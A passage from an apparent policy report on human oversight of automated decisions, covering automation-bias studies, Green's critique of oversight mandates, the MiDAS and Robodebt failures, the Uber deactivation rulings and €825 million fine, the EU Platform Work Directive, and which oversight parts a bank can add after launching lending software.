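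Nearly all of this evidence comes from controlled tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly artificial checking tasks or high-level theory, with little observation of people doing the job. Real reviewers have more at stake than experimental participants, but they also work under quotas and managers and see long runs of correct outputs.

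### Reviewers with preferences of their own

An error count can also hide who is harmed by the errors. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the result in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

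Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from either "fair" software, which ignored gender and nationality, or "generic" software, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of software had produced them.

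The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. When deciding alone, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair software, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic software, they discriminated against women and Italians.

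These reviewers knew that the software could discriminate, were completely free to overrule it, and often did. They still absorbed some of its bias, and they overruled the fair software partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

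The researchers tested the software on the same pool of applicants they had used to build it, so the earnings comparison may make it look better than it is. The software was also simple. A newer system might be more accurate, but it would not remove the reviewers' own preferences. A lender that wants to know whether its officers prevent discrimination has to compare outcomes for different groups before and after review, because the total number of errors could fall while one group's share of them rises.

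### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) applied this kind of evidence to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed the official's discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people could not reliably do what any of these policies required.

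His evidence includes officials who wrongly accepted a system's output and officials who wrongly overrode it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, and so detained more people. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Giving officials the freedom to disagree did not lead them to disagree in the right cases.

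Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, requiring it makes people more willing to accept software they ought to question. His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court had serious doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on the judge's discretion to address them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence has no purpose, and if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about it remain.

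Green's reading of the evidence now looks too sweeping. The clinicians who read knee scans caught most of the AI's errors, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which American child welfare staff overrode many mistakes by a screening tool. But his policy argument depends only on results varying too much for anyone to assume that oversight will work, and the newer studies support that.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a public agency would have to justify in writing why using one is appropriate. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also have to run experiments, first with lay people and then with the officials who would do the job, to show that people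 can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The agency would publish its report, and the plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Johannes Walter made a similar recommendation about the AI Act in a 2023 policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW. Walter argued that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

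Green's proposal is a demanding form of built-in oversight because the evidence has to exist before the first real case. It would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, and an experiment with a few dozen officials can't reproduce the boredom that sets in after months on the job. Green accepts part of this point and would have agencies keep monitoring overrides after launch. His proposal also fits public bodies better than private lenders, which have no elected council, though a bank's board could still ask for the same experiment before approving a model.

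### The person nearest the accident

Green also argues that oversight policies shift blame downwards. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective deserved some blame but had no say in that choice.

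The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a study of accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

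The finance reviewer with 96 seconds for each proposal is in a similar position. If the company wrongly freezes a customer's account, its log will contain the reviewer's name and approval, but probably not the name of the manager who set the workload or the developer who left the customer's recent payments off the screen. Having a reviewer makes the company's process look accountable, but an investigator who stops at the reviewer will not reach anyone who could prevent the next mistake.

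Elish's concept describes how blame shifts, but her cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. Sometimes operators really are at fault. A fair investigation would examine what the operator could see, how long they had to act, and whether they could have stopped the system.

Wilson and colleagues call empty claims of a human in the loop "humanwashing", and add that the law has rewarded them. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would not have covered systems in which a human played a role, so sellers had a reason to mention one. Wilson and colleagues accept the phrase "human in the loop" for systems that learn from human feedback, where a loop does exist. But that loop trains the system and does not protect the person whose case the system decides.

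The inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes goes further than Vaccaro and colleagues' results support. Their experiments measured losses relative to the AI alone, and a better AI raises that baseline. People who worked with an AI that outperformed them still did much better than people without one. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that a seller who says a human is involved has not shown that the human improves the system.

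### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Defenders of oversight can answer that these are failures of design, but many of the remedies they propose are untested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews published in October 2026, found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies without pulling together evidence on whether those remedies worked.

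Researchers have studied better interfaces the most, and explanations have been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In an experiment reported by RSNA, highlighting part of the image led physicians to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right. In a 2023 experiment covered in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when it also gave explanations. People seem to need feedback alongside an explanation to find out when it is misleading.

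Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's is more promising. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, accepts that this has improved results in experiments. It takes longer, since the officer has to read every file properly, so a bank that bought the software to save time may object. Reviewers may also do better with information the software lacks, as radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' study when they received background information about the patient that the AI did not have. A loan officer can add such information by telephoning an applicant about a gap in her income. Only rereading the data behind the score is less useful, because analysing that data is what the software does best.

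Selective review gives reviewers more time for each decision they check, and they may prefer it. Faas and colleagues asked small groups to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check everything, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses.

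How well selective review works depends on which cases the system flags for people to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that one system needed about a third more human review.

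The main weakness is errors that no program flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in US food benefits. If reviewers corrected 60 per cent of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 of the states and other jurisdictions that administer the benefits would meet a target for accurate payments by checking flagged cases alone, and 24 would meet it if they also kept some ordinary review. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, the numbers would be 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review helped more than perfect correction of flagged errors, because it could catch mistakes the AI had missed. The simulation uses assumed rates, so its results justify a trial but do not reliably predict what would happen.

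A related idea is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. The knee-scan study estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent. But another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding advice helped mainly when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, people did best if they saw all of its advice.

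Seeded test cases are the most direct way to measure h and f, and a company can use them before launch, as Spain's AI supervisor recommends. There is less evidence that they improve reviewers' performance. Because the bank knows the right answer to a case it has planted, it could give reviewers feedback that real lending decisions don't provide, but none of the experiments described here tested whether this helps. The teachers in *EduPanel* often noticed a planted error but left their own score unchanged, so a useful test has to record the reviewer's final decision as well as whether they noticed the error.

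Reviewers need the authority to override, since without it h is zero. The Joint Research Centre's participants and the American judges had plenty of authority but used it badly. Giving reviewers more freedom tends to raise f along with h. Some agencies make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, which probably discourages careless overrides and may discourage good ones too. Green lists this requirement among the measures researchers should evaluate. Automation bias persists even in people trained to check the machine.

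The last reply is that even if a reviewer catches nothing, someone affected by a decision should be able to find a person who will answer for it. This is a real benefit. Accountability might also improve accuracy. In RSNA's account of the mammography experiment, Dratsch, who led it, suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. But the evidence on accountability is thin. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that researchers often discussed it but rarely measured it.

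The argument also doesn't show that the reviewer should be the person held accountable. A senior manager, unlike a loan officer, can change the model, the workload and the screen. If the bank wants its officers to answer for individual refusals as well, it has to give them enough time to disagree with the software.

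## Systems that gained human review after deployment

Some organisations give reviewers a real role only after people have lost money or work because of software. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's benefits department replaced staff checks with software, then brought human judgement back after the people affected complained or sued. Uber had reviewers for some decisions about its drivers but, according to the Dutch data protection authority, none for others. British employers have promised to change how they use recruitment software, though they were not fined.

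### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Staff had previously decided whether an overpaid claimant had committed fraud, but MiDAS could decide this without them. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, where they disagreed, sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days, the system recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

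Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent. The discrepancies could also have innocent causes. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden income. A staff member could have cleared this up in minutes by phoning the employer.

The penalty was up to four times the overpaid amount, plus interest. A person whom the system accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when it did.

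Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem and sued in federal court in April 2015. In August, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings that no employee had examined. A later state law made this permanent by requiring an employee to examine the facts and independently conclude that the claimant had acted intentionally. To settle the federal case, the agency also agreed in 2017 to review its past fraud findings. An early batch of 22,427 automated findings had an error rate of 93 per cent, the figure most people quote. Error rates in the full review were lower but still very high.

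| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong. The lower error rate in the second row suggests that human involvement helped, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely. Either way, more than four in ten of the findings that involved staff wrongly accused someone of fraud. If the agency had reported only that staff took part in a third of its fraud findings, it would have given a very misleading impression of their quality.

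The agency refunded about $21 million. Compensation for the other consequences took much longer. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave the agreement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the fully automated findings had ended and long after the legislature and the courts had accepted the return of human judgement.

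### Robodebt and the evidence that staff stopped collecting

Australia's Department of Human Services automated a similar check on a larger scale. Its computers compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, which began with trials in 2015, the department told recipients to explain the mismatches themselves. It planned 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17.

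Benefit entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed a total for a longer period, usually a year. If a recipient did not supply payslips, which could be several years old, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period. For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The software would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, which would make her reports look false and produce a debt.

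In late 2016, recipients began comparing their letters in public, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme. In an April 2017 report, the ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. The department improved its letters but kept averaging incomes, which was the scheme's central flaw. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman, which helps explain why the ombudsman largely accepted a repair that left this flaw in place.

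In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop using averaged tax data alone to raise debts under the scheme and would look for further evidence of what people had earned. Days later, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato in this way was invalid.

Adding reviewers in 2016 would not necessarily have prevented the harm. Officers instructed to treat averaged income as sufficient proof would have approved the same unlawful debts, only more slowly. The old process worked better partly because staff obtained payslips, which contained the fortnightly figures that the tax records lacked. The department needed to restore this evidence as well as human review.

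When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million. Divided equally among those who had paid, the A$112 million would be less than A$300 each before legal costs.

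Evidence from the royal commission, which reported in 2023, showed that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The claimants had accepted an earlier settlement without knowing how early officials had received this warning. They used the new evidence to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Later review could not reverse all the harm, as the commission also heard from families who connected relatives' suicides with the debts.

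### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Michigan and Australia had largely removed people from the decision. Uber argued in court that its own human review was real.

Drivers in several countries lost access to Uber's app after its systems flagged them for fraud. In April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate some of them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the claim, so the court did not examine the work of its human reviewers.

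BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, describes a two-stage process at Uber. Software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. Four drivers challenged their deactivation. Uber had told all of them that it was final, and three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done.

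A lower court accepted Uber's account of the process, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023 (Turner, 2023). The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (judgment quoted in WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Uber could give no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide what to do next.

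The court therefore treated three of the deactivations as solely automated, which brought them under the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him first, which made human intervention plausible. The software and protocols were the same, which suggests that an interview can persuade a judge that a human was involved. A conversation can give the reviewer information that the software never had, and it leaves a record that someone can check later, though it doesn't prove that the decision was right.

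The court also required Uber to explain its decisions. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found that this didn't justify withholding everything. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on this case and two related ones against Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms. For people who have lost their income, that information can matter as much as the finding about the reviewers, because they can't effectively contest an accusation of fraud without knowing its basis.

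The drivers won but did not get the information quickly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* from Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks disputes over platform work. Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 for the failure, which concerned two drivers, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

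### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The fine concerned driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022 that, the authority found, nobody had reviewed even symbolically. The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

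According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and could temporarily or permanently block those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

Uber disputes much of this. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which also stopped drivers from earning and which the authority counted as violations.

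The fine reflects Uber's size as well as the number of drivers. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion and the authority imposed a little under half of that.

The violations for which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber have stopped, according to the authority's official summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber describes the policies as "discontinued years ago" and says it now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal. The summary does not evaluate the new review, and Uber's statement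 gives no figures for how often it reinstates a driver, which are the figures an outsider would most want to see after the 2023 judgment.

The authority accepted that Uber had ended the violations, but not that ending them excused them. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still disagree with the authority about the violations or the amount of the fine. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that arose from the same French complaint. According to an analysis from May cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, almost 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

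The fine goes to the state, not to the affected drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a claim published by the Dutch courts (Rechtspraak), another foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and decides who gets the ride. Having a person review every deactivation would not address either practice. The court has yet to rule on whether these frequent, small decisions affect a driver significantly enough for the Article 22 ban to apply.

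### A human decision for every platform worker

Since the period covered by the fine, the EU has written a more specific rule for this kind of work, the Platform Work Directive of 2024. It covers companies that organise work such as ride-hailing and food delivery through apps and websites. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

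Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for a contract or for the worker's consent. It also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform could no longer block a driver automatically while investigating suspected fraud. Human review will be expensive at scale. A platform that flagged 600 accounts a day and spent 15 minutes reviewing each would need 150 hours of work a day, or more than 20 full-time staff. It would also need a reviewer on duty at night in case a passenger reported a dangerous driver.

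Articles 10 and 11 of the directive add duties before and after the individual decision:

- The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them.
- It may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job.
- At least every two years, and with workers' representatives, it must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment.
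- If it finds infringements of workers' rights or a high risk of discrimination, it must act to prevent them, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.
- A worker must receive written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

The protection against dismissal addresses a risk that most oversight rules ignore. A reviewer in Kraków who reinstated more drivers than a manager wanted would have had good reason to worry about losing their job.

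The rule requires a human being to decide but does not specify how carefully. If a platform's staff rubber-stamped suspensions, drivers could rely on the 2023 judgment under the GDPR and ask courts to read the directive in the same way. Read literally, the directive also requires a platform to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, but gives the platform two weeks to answer a worker's request for review. A driver who asked on the tenth day could receive a timely answer after the deadline for correction had passed.

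Where the rules concern data protection, authorities can impose fines up to the same maximum as in the Uber case. However, a directive generally binds companies only once member states have put it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's survey of the member states. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, gives the same total and adds that unions fear some of the other countries will weaken their existing labour laws.

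*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, gave a slightly lower count of three states, without Lithuania. It found that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France, where the complaint against Uber began, was still drafting its law. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. In The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the European Commission urges governments to finish "swiftly, fully and effectively". Drivers in the other 23 countries still rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

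The delay matters because wrongful deactivation may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those people of wrongdoing, so roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had been deactivated and then cleared. The survey relies on workers' own reports and doesn't measure any platform's error rate in Europe, but it suggests that a competent reviewer would find many errors to correct.

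### British employers and commitments without fines

In the UK, the ICO examined recruitment software before any comparable scandal forced it to. Its review, published in March 2026, found that many "decision support" tools were making the decisions in practice. The ICO had engaged with more than 30 employers and secured commitments from them without imposing fines.

An employer can respond to such a finding by giving recruiters real influence over the decision before a rejection goes out, or by admitting that software decides and offering human intervention on request. The second approach helps only applicants who know they can ask. According to PPC Land, research by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

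The ICO had used persuasion with the software's suppliers before. In audits published in November 2024, it made almost 300 recommendations to companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. This suggests that negotiation produces agreement easily, but it may also be that the recommendations were not very demanding, or that companies saw agreement as the easiest way to end an audit.

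The ICO's acceptance of the employers' commitments is provisional because they concern future applicants. To find out whether the commitments worked, the ICO would have to return to the employers, sample rejections, and check who had considered them and how often the recruiter had departed from the software's ranking. It would also help to know what happened to suitable candidates rejected earlier. Unlike a driver whose account stops working, these candidates may never suspect a mistake, so they are unlikely to bring the kind of complaint that started the Uber case.

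### Voluntary, negotiated and forced repair

Organisations can make voluntary repairs quickly because they control them. A bank that notices a problem can have officers reading refusals the next day, without first agreeing with a regulator about who was at fault. The weakness is that the bank also decides what to fix and whom to tell. Uber's change was only partly voluntary. It came before the authority's order, but the French drivers had complained in 2020 and other drivers were already suing in Amsterdam.

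Negotiated repair gives an outsider some influence over the terms, and how much depends on what happens if the talks fail. The British employers dealt with a regulator that could investigate and fine them but had chosen to begin with persuasion. Michigan's agency was negotiating with claimants who had a strong federal case, and it had to reopen tens of thousands of old findings. This was far more demanding than a promise to do better, and the public learned the scale of the failure from the resulting error rates.

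Where courts, investigations or regulators forced the issue, money often followed, but late:

| System | Automated decisions in dispute | What changed | When the people affected received or won money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 to August 2015 | Employees had to make findings of fraud | Refunds by 2017, damages approved in 2024 |
| Robodebt | 2015 to November 2019 | The department needed evidence besides averaged income | Refunds from 2020, further compensation agreed in 2020 and 2025 |
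| Uber | 2018 to 2022 | Uber reports human reviews and appeals | Nothing from the 2026 fine, and a class action is in preparation |

Michigan restored human decisions within two years, while Australia took more than four to abandon averaging. Australians were no slower to complain, but the department answered the first wave of complaints with better letters, which relieved some of the pressure on it without changing how it calculated debts. Green argues that ineffective safeguards can make a flawed system more acceptable, and this danger applies to repairs as much as to the original design.

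Acceptance also meant something different to each party. The Dutch authority could confirm that violations had ended without endorsing Uber's new process. Judges who approved the settlements decided that the terms were fair to the claimants, not that the agencies' reviewers were now competent. A claimant may accept a payment just because they are tired of litigation.

### Repairs that never become cases

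All this evidence comes from cases where somebody had a reason to publicise the addition of human review. Suppose a lender finds, in the second week of using its software, that it misreads the income of self-employed applicants. The lender assigns an officer to those files, reopens 40 refusals, apologises and lends to the 25 people who should have had a loan. Nobody sues, and no journalist hears about it. Cases like this may be the most common kind of oversight added after deployment, or they may be rare. Court records and newspapers can't show which, because they contain almost none of them.

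The cases that become public are unusual in that they involved many people or a famous company, the losses were easy to express in money, and lawyers, unions or campaigners were willing to work on them for years. The 171 French drivers needed a human rights organisation to take their complaint to a regulator, and the fine came six years later. People with the same grievance against a small delivery firm would probably have given up and found other work.

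Comparing Robodebt with a successful product such as the eye test IDx-DR can misleadingly suggest that built-in oversight works and later oversight fails. The comparison sets a disaster that led to a royal commission against a product that passed a trial. Built-in oversight can also fail, whether or not the failure becomes public. Uber's risk team was already in place when the company deactivated the drivers who won in 2023, so late oversight was not the problem in their case.

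A fairer comparison would select a group of systems before their outcomes were known and record every change to their human review, including the uneventful ones. The British review comes closest because it examined a group of employers rather than a single scandal. However, it covered only a small part of the labour market, with more than 30 employers, and the ICO did not set out to compare early with late oversight. The evaluations required every two years under the Platform Work Directive could eventually provide better evidence. Platforms must send the results to workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for them, but the directive does not require platforms to publish them.

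## What can be added later and what cannot

An organisation can add some parts of human oversight to a running system far more easily than others. In 2013, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused claimants of fraud before anyone had telephoned them. The agency put employees back in charge of fraud findings within two years, but it was too late to call those claimants before they were accused.

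### Adding oversight to a running system

Suppose a bank launches its lending software in January without human oversight and decides in July to add it. The table shows what the bank could still do and what it would already have lost.

| Part of oversight | Can the bank add it in July? | What must already exist | What the bank has lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Yes, but only for new decisions | Software that can record events | Evidence about six months of decisions |
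| Explanations | Yes for new decisions, sometimes for old ones | The data and model version behind each decision | Applicants' chance to contest a refusal in time |
| Alerts | Yes, sometimes better than before launch | A measure to watch and a known normal range | Early warning of failures since January |
| Delay before a decision takes effect | Usually, unless customers need an instant answer | A point where the bank can hold the result | The chance to stop refusals it has already sent |
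| Override | Yes, if other systems accept the changed result | A delay, or effects that the bank can reverse | Corrections that would now come too late |
| Safe stop | With difficulty | Another way to process applications | The ability to halt a failure without stranding applicants |
| Trained staff | Yes, within weeks or months | Authority, time and a usable screen | Meaningful review of every earlier decision |
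| Appeals | Yes, even for old decisions | Records, and a way to contact people | Opportunities that have gone, such as a house purchase |
| Monitoring | Yes | Logs and data on outcomes | A record of how the system performed at the start |

If the bank has kept every application and every version of the model, it can rerun an old application to recover the score, but it can't recover what an officer saw on the screen or how long the file was open.

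The bank also has to keep its logs long enough. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A new Colorado law requires companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Three years can be too short. Michigan's agency began using its software to accuse people in October 2013 and agreed to review its past findings only in 2017, so a three-year minimum would have let it delete the earliest records before the review.

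A bank's explanations may depend on documents that only its suppliers could have written. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies that build products on other developers' models to obtain the original developers' documentation, as far as reasonably possible, and pass it on to their customers. If a developer never recorded which kinds of data it used for training, a bank further down the supply chain may be unable to find out later.

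An override button takes little programming, but it only helps if the changed result reaches everyone who relied on the old one. If software freezes a customer's account on Monday and an officer reverses the decision on Thursday, the customer's rent payment may already have bounced. Delaying each freeze by an hour so that an officer can check it would avoid this harm, but it would give a real fraudster another hour to empty the account. A lender that sends its decision letters overnight can easily add a delay for review, but a shop that promises credit at the till would have to stop offering instant decisions.

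The safe stop is often the hardest part to add, because the applications need somewhere else to go. A bank that has dismissed its underwriters cannot switch off the software without also stopping lending. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune cites a prediction by the research company Gartner that 30 per cent of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029. A prediction is weak evidence, but it points to a real exception to the rule that a company can train staff later. New reviewers can learn to use a screen in a week, but someone who has never assessed a loan without software may need years to learn how.

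What the bank needs to add depends on what it wants from oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they correct the wrong outputs and trust the right ones, ideally well enough to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. The bank could arrange a handover in July by installing a safe stop and recalling a few underwriters. Error detection and synergy would take longer, because the bank would also have to find out how well its reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones.

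### What only use reveals

The advantage of waiting until July is that the bank would know more about how its system goes wrong by then. An alert for unusual refusal rates works best when the bank knows the usual rate, and real mistakes make better training cases than invented ones.

Testing before launch can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the software misreads the income of one applicant in 5,000, such as people paid in two currencies. A test on 1,000 applications has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such applicant. A bank that handles 10,000 applications a month would see about two such cases in that time. Tests also can't show how reviewers behave after six months of mostly correct outputs, or whether applicants learn to phrase their answers to please the software.

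The AI Act therefore makes some oversight after launch compulsory, however well the provider designed the system. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including the Article 14 requirement that people can oversee it effectively. The monitoring plan is built-in oversight, because the provider must write it before the sale as part of the technical documentation. Any check that the provider adds because of what it learns from monitoring is later oversight.

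Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority once it has established that the system caused it or probably did. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, since a hurried repair could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

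A pattern of discriminatory loan refusals could count as a serious incident under the Act, which requires deployers to monitor their systems and tell the provider about such incidents. The provider has no contact with applicants and depends heavily on the bank for data, but a bank that compares only its monthly totals may not notice the pattern.

Repairing oversight later can also create new obligations. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system generally has to repeat the conformity assessment, unless it planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Makers of medical software can similarly have planned changes approved in advance. Providers therefore benefit from considering early which parts of their oversight they may need to strengthen. Because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules, Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect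 on lending or recruitment software before December 2027.

### Appeals in place of earlier involvement

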